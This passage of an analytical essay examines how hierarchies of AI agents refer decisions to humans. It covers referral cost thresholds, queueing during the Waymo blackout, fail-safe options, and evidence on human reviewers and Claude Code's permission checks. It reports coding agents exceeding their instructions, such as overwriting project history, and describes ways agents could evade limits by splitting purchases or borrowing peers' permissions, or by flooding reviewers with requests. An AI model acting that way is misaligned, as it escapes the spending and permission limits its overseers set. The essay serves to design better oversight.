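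The example is also less about groups of agents than the paper's title suggests. A single lending agent would produce the same kind of gap, because the local check tests consistency, not approval rates. Adding agents spreads the result over more decisions and makes it harder to notice. The example still shows that a node can pass its check while the institution breaks a rule about overall results, if nobody checks those results.

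The proposed remedy uses two filters to sort actions into three categories: those the institution prohibits, those a particular agent may currently take alone, and the rest. The lending examples are invented.

| Category | Who may authorise the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | The agent itself | Lend £3,000 |
| Referable | Someone with more authority | Lend £30,000 |
| Prohibited | Nobody | Use an applicant's ethnicity in the score |

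The prohibited category is a useful addition to Gillespie's scheme, in which a node with no permitted plan passes its problem to a superior. If the care robot's best plan is to force a patient to take a tablet, no node above it should be able to approve the plan.

Sorting one loan at a time would still miss the approval gap, so the design links the sorting to a monitor that covers all the agents. If the agents' combined results drift, the monitor can immediately move some actions from permitted to referable. Moving them back requires documented human approval.

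### Two routes for a referral

Even if the limits fit together well, much of the system's safety depends on who may approve an exception. Gillespie's referrals go up one level at a time, so a machine may settle them. In AESP, every referral goes straight to the human, and a parent agent cannot approve a request from its sub-agent.

Suppose a subordinate with a £1,000 limit wants to buy a laptop for £1,400. Under Gillespie's scheme, its automated superior has £2,000 to spend and can approve the purchase without the human hearing of it. The subordinate's limit is therefore only the point at which it must ask another machine. With machine approval, it can spend as much as the highest automated node above it is allowed to, so the human should think hardest about that node's limit.

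Referring decisions one level at a time greatly reduces the number that reach a human. In an invented example, nodes refer 100 decisions a day, and each of two automated levels settles 80% of what it receives. The upper level then receives 20 decisions and the human receives 4. If the automated levels get 2% of the other 96 wrong, they make about two mistakes a day in decisions that were never referred to the human.

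Gillespie lets the human inspect information from any level, but in longer chains that may be impossible. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a chain in which agent A delegates to B, and B to C. Often A cannot monitor C directly, so it relies on B's signed reports and on evidence that B monitors C properly. If B has wrongly approved an action, it will probably report that action as authorised.

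An automated superior may also make the same mistakes as its subordinate, and one built on the same model is a weak check. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models. When two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

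AESP avoids letting machines approve requests without a human seeing them. Each request that fails the checks goes to the human with the reason it failed and the chain of agents above the one asking. The human can approve, reject or change the request, and by default has 30 minutes to answer.

| | Level by level | Straight to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Who can approve | Any superior with the authority, human or machine | Only the human |
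| Main cost | Mistakes by automated superiors | Delay and the human's time |
| What the human doesn't see | Everything that automated superiors settle | Only actions that passed the checks |

Wang recognises the danger of careless approvals and gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes. That leaves the human 36 seconds for each, and AESP does not limit the rate of requests. Sending requests directly to the human also makes no use of what the superiors know. If two tasks need the same truck, the human would first have to find out what the trucks are for.

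A specifier can combine the routes by sending clashes over trucks and deadlines up level by level, and large payments and anything irreversible straight to the human. Gillespie's triggers for certain critical actions already resemble this approach. A daily list of what the higher nodes approved would let the human check a sample of the rest.

### Trades between peers

Nodes on the same level can also settle matters among themselves, without referring to a higher node or a human. Gillespie lets designers decide whether task managers may exchange resources or parts of tasks, or whether the manager above must dictate every change. Local trades save that manager work but may leave its world model out of date.

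Suppose the node that manages deliveries lends a truck at noon to the node that manages repairs. The node above them still lists the truck as available for deliveries, so at one o'clock it promises a customer a delivery by three. All three nodes have acted within their authority, but there is no truck to carry the parcel.

Nodes can also use trades to get around their limits. If a node with a £1,000 limit needs equipment costing £1,800, it can pay for half and ask a peer with the same limit to pay for the rest. Neither node has to refer the purchase. Reserving both limits from the parent's £2,000 budget doesn't prevent this, because £1,800 is within that budget. The parent would need to detect that the two payments are for one purchase.

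A node can use a peer's permission in the same way. For example, a node that may read confidential files but not send email could ask a peer that may send email to forward a summary. Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume the requests they receive are authorised, and that systems often don't recheck authority when one agent gives work to another. There may also be no complete record of what happened, because the details are scattered across several agents.

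Attenuation is a possible remedy. If a request carried the scope of the node that made it, the peer could act only within the overlap of the two scopes. The overlap here doesn't include sending email, so the peer would have to refuse the request or refer it to a higher node or a human. This works only if every request between peers passes through software that attaches and checks the scope.

A task can also pass back and forth between agents that are barely qualified for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes this problem and suggests a waiting period before anyone may reassign the task, or a fee that rises with each transfer.

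Gillespie's general rule is that the next level up must authorise any transfer of a task. If the superior has to approve each trade separately, it must do the work that trading was supposed to save. It could instead approve a range of trades in advance. For example, it might let task managers swap trucks of the same size for an afternoon, but each swap would take effect only once the superior's schedule shows it.

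## When should a node refer, and what if no answer comes in time?

A human can answer only so many referrals a day. If a node refers every slightly risky action, its serious questions wait behind trivial ones. If it refers too few, it does harm that a human would have prevented. Whoever sets the node's limits can look for a sensible point in between by comparing the time a review takes with the harm it is likely to prevent.

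### The simplest threshold

Suppose a node may take a certain type of action alone only if the chance of harm is low enough. Four quantities determine how low that is:

- p, the chance that the action causes harm
- H, the cost of the harm
- r, the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful action and stops it
- c, the cost of one review

If the node acts alone, the expected loss is pH. If it refers, somebody pays for the review and the reviewer still misses some harmful actions, so the expected loss is c + (1 − r)pH. Referring is cheaper when

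p × r × H > c

or, as a threshold on the chance of harm,

p > c / (rH)

Suppose the harm would cost £10,000, the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions and a review costs £5 (these figures, like those in the later calculations, are invented). The threshold for referring is then a probability of harm of 5 / (0.8 × 10,000), or 1 in 1,600. The node should therefore refer an action even when it is 99.9% sure the action is harmless, because that leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm.

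The rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to wrong readings, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to name the character, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1970 reject rule has the machine decline whenever its chance of error exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error, assuming that a correct reading causes no loss. The formula above reduces to this rule if the reviewer catches every error, and the threshold in the example would then be 1 in 2,000.

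The threshold falls as the stakes rise. It is 1 in 16 for a harm of £100 and 1 in 160,000 for a harm of £1 million. If the harm would cost less than £6.25, a review isn't worth paying for even when the harm is certain. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes rise.

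A reviewer may block a safe action by mistake, but the simple formula also assumes that a review can only prevent harm. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes such mistakes in its rule. If the reviewer in the example wrongly blocks 20% of safe actions, and each blocked action costs £50, the threshold rises to about 1 in 530. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) assumes instead that a fixed share of items are still wrong after review. If the software's own error rate is lower than that share, referring increases errors, even when the review is free.

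The hardest quantity to find is p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Small probabilities are difficult to estimate. To be 95% confident that a type of action causes harm less than once in 1,600 times, engineers would need to see about 4,800 similar actions without any harm, and about 480,000 for a threshold of once in 160,000. A well-run system also produces few disasters to learn from, because it refers the dangerous cases. According to *Removable Defects*, the examples for training a danger detector therefore have to come from history, simulation or the failures of other systems. The same paper cites a proof that a threshold on a system's own confidence is not the best referral rule when the system has limited ability, and concludes that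 the detector should be a separate function.

For the gravest actions, a specifier should name the type of action and require a referral every time, as Gillespie does with triggers for certain critical actions. This is safer than relying on an estimate of p. The formula suits frequent decisions with moderate stakes, where engineers can collect enough cases to check the node's estimates.

### How many referrals reach the human

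Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its detector flags 95% of the dangerous decisions for referral, but also 2% of the safe ones.

| | Referred to the human | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Safe | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| Total | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The human gets about 209 referrals a day, of which fewer than 10 are warranted. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about ten and a half hours, more than one person's working day. The system also makes one dangerous decision every two days without referring it.

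Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, about 95% of the referrals the human sees are false alarms, because safe decisions are so much more common than dangerous ones. A specifier checking whether a detector meets Gillespie's demand for few false alarms has to look at the share of referrals that are false, which depends on both the detector and how rare danger is.

The referrals are still worth the money, since they cost about £1,050 a day and a reviewer who catches 80% of the dangerous ones prevents about £76,000 of harm. Without a detector, the system should refer all 10,000 decisions according to the formula, because the average chance of harm, 1 in 1,000, is above the threshold of 1 in 1,600. That would take 500 hours of review a day, or more than sixty people. The formula sets no limit on how many £5 reviews an organisation can buy, so the specifier has to check the workload separately.

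A more sensitive detector can greatly increase the workload. Suppose engineers adjust the detector so that it flags 99% of dangerous decisions, but also 10% of safe ones. The human now gets about 800 more referrals a day, which take another 40 hours to review and include only 0.4 more dangerous decisions. Each additional referral has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being dangerous, so it fails the formula's test as well.

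Referrals also have to queue. A reviewer who needs three minutes for each can handle 20 an hour. If the 209 referrals arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, 26 come in every hour, and about 49 are still waiting at the end of the day. Even below 20 an hour, delays grow long if referrals arrive at random and some take longer than others. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 9 minutes when 15 referrals arrive an hour and 57 minutes when 19 do. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore adds a congestion cost to the reviewer's time, equal to the extra waiting that a little more review causes for everyone else. In a busy office, this cost can far exceed the £5.

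When there are too few reviewers, the node should refer the cases where review is likely to save the most. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* proves that, if the probabilities are accurate and the reviewer's errors are independent of the case, each additional review saves no more than the one before. An organisation can therefore cut the least valuable referrals first without losing much.

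*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* has the interface between human and machine monitor the workload through signs such as how quickly the human responds. When the interface predicts an overload, it presents ways to reduce it. This matters for the formula because a hurried reviewer may approve referrals without reading them properly. If the catch rate in the example fell from 80% to 10%, the same ten and a half hours of review would stop about one dangerous decision a day instead of nearly eight.

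### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m., according to its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed and waited for an answer, which usually came promptly.

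The filing gives most of the sequence of events, and Mass Transit (2026) adds a text message from the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, but the cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and answers slow down |
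| 17:46 | The mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of all these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

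At least three of the stopped cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's account of a public hearing in March 2026. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The telephone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

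Waymo adopted the confirmation rule out of caution when it first put its cars into service, and says the rule worked during smaller power cuts. A single car that asks for help at a confusing junction takes a moment of a remote worker's attention. The simple threshold treats each referral as a separate event, but the December power cut led many cars to ask for help at the same time.

Even a modest overload can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour but receive 700. After one hour, 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes 10 minutes to reach the front of the queue. After two hours, 200 cars are waiting and the delay is 20 minutes. Waiting cars can also hold each other up. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free the cars in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance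 handles each car separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The sequence of events supports this, since the cars followed their referral rule while Waymo kept offering rides for almost an hour after the requests had surged.

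Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which tells the cars why the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, the company added that it had given hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many remote operators it has for each car, or when it would have the capacity to answer faster.

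The blackout mark is probably the most useful of these changes, because cars would send fewer referrals. Hiring enough staff for a citywide power cut would leave most of them idle on an ordinary day. But if Waymo marked the wrong area, every car there would make the same mistake. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a signal can receive neither the mark nor a human's answer.

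### Why a fast node cannot wait for a slow superior

A robotaxi at a junction can at least wait for a minute. Many nodes have far less time. In 4D/RCS, each level plans roughly five to twelve times further ahead than the level below it, and makes new plans correspondingly less often. Albus and colleagues give these illustrative figures for their battalion:

| Level | Plans ahead | Makes a new plan about every |
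|---|---|---|
| Servo (individual motors) | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |
| Primitive (steering, braking) | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
| Subsystem (driving as a whole) | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds |
| Section (a group of vehicles) | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Platoon | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| Company | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Battalion | 24 hours | 2 hours |

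Suppose a motor controller on a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second refers a decision to the vehicle level. It may have to wait up to 5 seconds for the next plan there, and the vehicle may travel 50 metres in that time. If the question goes on to the platoon and waits 5 minutes, the vehicle may travel 3 kilometres, and the answer will concern a place it has already left.

The referral formula can include time. Let q be the chance that an answer arrives before the node has to act, and w the cost of waiting for it. If the node goes ahead when no answer comes, a referral is worthwhile when

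p × q × r × H > c + w

If the chance of a timely answer is 50% and waiting costs £15, the threshold in the first example rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 200. A human reviewer has practically no chance of answering a motor controller in time, so a referral is pointless however dangerous the action may be. Waiting also affects people outside the system. In San Francisco, a slow answer lost Waymo some fares and delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes.

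A specifier can deal with this by giving the fastest nodes simple physical limits to apply without referring, such as a maximum steering angle. Questions that need judgement should go to a level that looks far enough ahead to refer them early. In 4D/RCS, the vehicle level uses maps that extend about 500 metres. If such a vehicle detected a dark traffic signal at that distance while travelling at 10 metres per second, it would have 50 seconds to get an answer before it arrived. If it referred the question only on reaching the junction, it would have to stop and wait. Referring early would prevent many stops on ordinary days, though it would not have cleared a backlog like Waymo's.

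### What a node can do without an answer

Even a well-timed question may go unanswered because the reviewer is busy or the connection has failed. The node then has four main options.

| Option | Where it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The node is in a safe place and nobody urgently needs it | The stopped node becomes a hazard |
| Continue under standing orders | The orders cover the next steps and conditions change slowly | The orders are out of date |
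| Pass authority to a deputy | A deputy is available and knows the situation | Two deputies both take charge, or the deputy fails for the same reason as the superior |
| Use authority granted in advance | Planners can foresee the situation in detail | The real situation differs from the one they foresaw |

#### Stopping

Gillespie's 2022 paper describes a planetary rover that works alone for long periods, with instructions from Earth or a relay satellite. A radio signal from Earth takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so a rover there often has to manage without an immediate answer. If it is on firm, level ground and has enough power, it can usually wait until the next day and lose only research time.

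Stopping the same rover may be less safe when astronauts visit. In Gillespie's example, they rely on it for support, and if it halted while carrying their spare oxygen, it could endanger them. The fail-safe action therefore has to depend on who needs the node as well as where it is.

Exactly where a car stops matters more, because a car in the middle of a junction can block a fire engine, while one parked at the kerb is out of the way. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park. That is a better fail-safe action than stopping on the spot, though a car in solid traffic may not be able to reach the kerb.

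Waiting can also make things worse. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes a later case in which Waymo cars idled in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out, then blocked the road for hours. A car with a flat battery cannot drive on even if a human tells it to. A specifier who chooses stopping as the fail-safe action should therefore say how long the node may stay stopped and what it must do before it loses the ability to move.

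#### Continuing under standing orders

Under standing orders, the node carries on with what it already has authority to do. 4D/RCS supports this by including the next action, goal and deadline in each command, along with the current ones. A section of vehicles that loses contact just after receiving a command therefore has goals for about the next 20 minutes, while a motor controller has them for only about a tenth of a second.

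These orders are safest when they expire automatically. A train that loses radio contact can continue to the end of its movement authority because the control centre has reserved that track for it. An army vehicle has no such guarantee, because the enemy may destroy a bridge on its route after the orders are given. It therefore also needs conditions that cancel the orders, such as a sensor reading that contradicts the map.

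A specifier must also decide what silence means when a node has referred an action. If silence counts as a refusal, the node does nothing new, which is sensible for a large payment. If silence counts as permission after a time limit, the node gains authority when its reviewers are too busy to supervise it. An attacker could exploit this rule by flooding the reviewers with trivial requests until the time limit passes. Silence should therefore never count as permission for an action that could do serious or irreversible harm.

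#### Passing authority to a deputy

A deputy can be another human or a machine. After the San Francisco power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A second control centre could take some of the requests when the first has too many. It would do little for cars that had lost their mobile connection unless it could reach them another way.

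Albus and colleagues give each army vehicle a "surrogate chain of command", a software copy of the nodes above it, because vehicles may have only occasional, unreliable contact with their commanders. In their example, the copies of the section, platoon and company plan ten minutes, one hour and five hours ahead, respectively. The copies estimate what the real superiors would order if they were in contact. They also let any vehicle take over a superior's duties if necessary.

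This arrangement keeps a vehicle useful when it is alone, but it fits poorly with Gillespie's rule that a node cannot widen its own range. A vehicle that refers a question to a copy of its superior running on its own computer may in effect be approving its own request. The copy also relies on the same information as the vehicle, so it may repeat the error that led to the question. A specifier could let the copy choose routes and timings but not authorise anything, such as firing a weapon, that the vehicle couldn't already do alone.

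Two vehicles that have lost contact with each other could also both take over as platoon commander and give conflicting orders. An agreed order of succession doesn't fully solve this, because a vehicle that hears nothing from its superior can't tell whether the superior is destroyed or out of range. Dividing the ground or the tasks beforehand is safer, because two commanders at once would then do little damage.

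Gillespie suggests a temporary surrogate chain for a different problem, which arises when the leader of a small team also manages individual tasks. When the leader has to concentrate on urgent matters, a surrogate could handle some of the other work, or the leader could postpone a task and let the system manage the minor consequences automatically.

#### Authority granted in advance

Standing orders let a node continue with its present authority, while authority granted in advance lets it do more if specified conditions arise. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a way to grant authority in advance to weapons and other military systems. Some of these systems, such as defences against cyber attacks, act too fast for a human to follow. Others, such as a submarine drone that crosses an ocean over many weeks, act so slowly that a human supervisor's attention drifts. Large swarms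 are also hard to supervise because many machines act at once.

Devitt models the "advance control directive" on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide. Care directives emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted to refuse treatment near the end of life. In a control directive, a commander would state beforehand what a machine may and may not do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for human control.

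The planning would take place in simulation. The commander would work with lawyers, technical experts and people with operational experience, and they would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a human could follow each decision. They would then write down, among other things:

- the machine's abilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions that the directive assumes
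- the types of mission that it authorises, with their limits
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine
- the records that the machine must keep

During the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive. When contact resumed, it would send the commander a record of its actions.

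Devitt considers the method least controversial for tasks such as sending robots into a tunnel to find trapped miners. The harder cases include failures to act. Suppose a military drone vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat full of civilians. Helping them would reveal the drone's position, but they might drown if it doesn't. If the planners never discussed this, the drone has no instruction that fits and no contact with anyone who could give it one.

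Devitt warns that the medical model has a weakness, with ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. They fail because a patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely cover the choices that arise. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that, unlike a patient, a machine cannot change its mind or depart from the authorised actions, and that planners can restrict it to a few functions they understand well. This makes the machine predictable, but it will also keep following its directive after the facts behind the directive have changed. The directive therefore needs an expiry time, a clear test for whether its assumptions still hold, and a fail-safe action if they don't.

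A robotaxi could use a much simpler directive. For example, a city and a company might agree that a car at a traffic light that has gone dark may wait 60 seconds for an answer. After that, it could cross at up to 10 km/h if its sensors show that the whole junction is clear and no emergency vehicle is approaching. Otherwise it would have to pull over, or move as far out of the traffic lanes as it could. Engineers could test the 60-second wait and the speed limit in advance. It is harder to establish whether the car has correctly recognised an empty junction on an unlit street, and the safety of the agreement would depend on that judgement.

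## Does the human at the top really decide?

A referral that reaches the responsible human in time may still protect nobody, because the human can approve the request without judging it. If the human approves every request, the highest machine in the hierarchy in effect sets its own limits.

### What the human needs in order to decide

Suppose the care robot has offered a heart drug three times, the patient has refused it each time, and the robot alerts a nurse. These details are invented.

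| What the human needs | Example |
|---|---|
| The proposed action and its effect | Leave tonight's dose until morning, a gap of 24 hours between doses |
| The reason for the referral | After three refusals, the robot may make no more offers alone |
| The options considered | Offer again in an hour, ring the patient's daughter, or send a nurse |
| Enough time | The nurse has 40 minutes before the dose is too late |
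| Competence | The nurse knows the drug and can look up the patient's history |
| A real power to refuse | If the nurse says no, the robot does not skip the dose, and somebody is free to visit |

The last row is easy to get wrong. A nurse who may refuse the robot's plan but has no colleague to send instead will probably approve it. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) similarly says that if a doctor disputes diagnostic software's conclusion, the corrected result has to take effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

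In 2024, Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want the oversight to achieve its purpose. A reviewer paid for each referral cleared could meet the first three conditions but fail the last.

A description of the proposed action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action itself. For example, a request to email a report to a client looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent earlier pasted salary data into the report. The action carried out can also differ from the one the user approved, so the custodian in SUDP carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description.

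Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted to know whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. They can't learn any of this from a bare request to approve a command.

### Three kinds of human involvement

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to distinguish real human influence from the appearance of it. They model the machine as a program that can pause at certain points, send a question to an outside "oracle", here a human, and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results. The human's power to halt the machine doesn't count, because halting produces no result.

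Counting the real queries gives three kinds of involvement, which Chiodo and colleagues illustrate with a route planner.

| Kind | Real queries | What the driver does | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Accepts or rejects one route | Over-reliance on the machine, fatigue, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Chooses from several routes | Confusing or incomplete options, too little time, one biased judgement with no backup |
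| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed maximum | Helps to choose the destination, the timing and the stops as the plan develops | Unclear roles, fatigue, biases that build up, many small exchanges that barely change the result |

The same referral rule can produce any of the three, depending on what the human can do. If the human can only approve a plan or stop the node, they are a trivial monitor. If the human picks from the options the lower nodes considered, as Gillespie wants, the referral is an endpoint action. If the human can question the nodes, change a constraint and ask for new plans, the referral becomes an involved interaction.

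Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. The questions can also make a large choice manageable. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one route from over a million, a list too long for any driver to choose from. But involved interaction makes it harder to trace which answer or calculation caused a failure. The paper's list of failures comes from consultations with startups and from earlier research, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

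Their example of trivial monitoring is a fatal crash in March 2018, when Uber was testing a self-driving car. The employee at the wheel had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected a pedestrian crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, but for the next 4.1 seconds it misclassified the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for about 6 seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

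A driver watching the road might have braked in time, but the warning came too late for anyone who waited for it, so it was useless as a referral.

### Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

People often rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

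Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of an AI's suggestions. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

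Some of this may be deference to advice in general. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in the same paper, humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. So replacing the node's recommendation with a colleague's might not make the reviewer more critical.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a much lower rate when it compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from a decision-support system, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Answering first may have protected them, though the experiment did not isolate that effect. It also measured only how often people followed wrong advice,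 not how often they missed a problem because the system didn't flag it.

There is also evidence that laboratory studies exaggerate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who were paid to finish quickly and had no stake in the answer. In those of the nine where experts did realistic tasks, the bias was much weaker. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since they were experts reading the kind of image they read at work.

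The experiment closest to a referral comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job in a test environment. Partway through, the firm replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

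Only 143 of the humans, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic check built on a language model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The humans caught only 6 that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully. Even so, the 13.6% catch rate is far below the 80% assumed in the earlier referral calculation. At 13.6%, with the same £10,000 harm and £5 review, a referral is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 272, compared with 1 in 1,600 before.

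### How users of coding agents answer permission requests

Coding agents provide the largest record of people answering referrals in ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests. The planted commands are better evidence of carelessness, because the right answer was known and most people got it wrong.

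Many users also turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule to allow certain commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which comes close to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

This tendency grows with experience. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% after 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those who had used it around ten times.

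These users seem to have exchanged approving each step for watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, and an interruption can redirect the agent as well as stop it. But an interruption comes too late for a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Part of the change may also be a matter of preference, because manual approval was the default and new users may not have found the setting yet. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study, raises a similar possibility.

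*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with coding agents and files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to the trouble in 105 of them. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, which some users had chosen because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 of the 105, the request gave the user too little information. In one case, the agent asked for permission to run a setup script, a routine step in installing software, without showing what the script would do to the user's files.

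Anthropic responded by moving most decisions to its automatic check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the human again. In Gillespie's terms, the check is an automated superior that settles most referrals itself.

The check acting as the superior makes mistakes too. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

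Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check, the agent caused serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

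### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A developer who approves a bad command may lose a day's work, whereas the operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had to judge a machine's recommendation to kill.

Patriot tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people.

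#### The Tornado

Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

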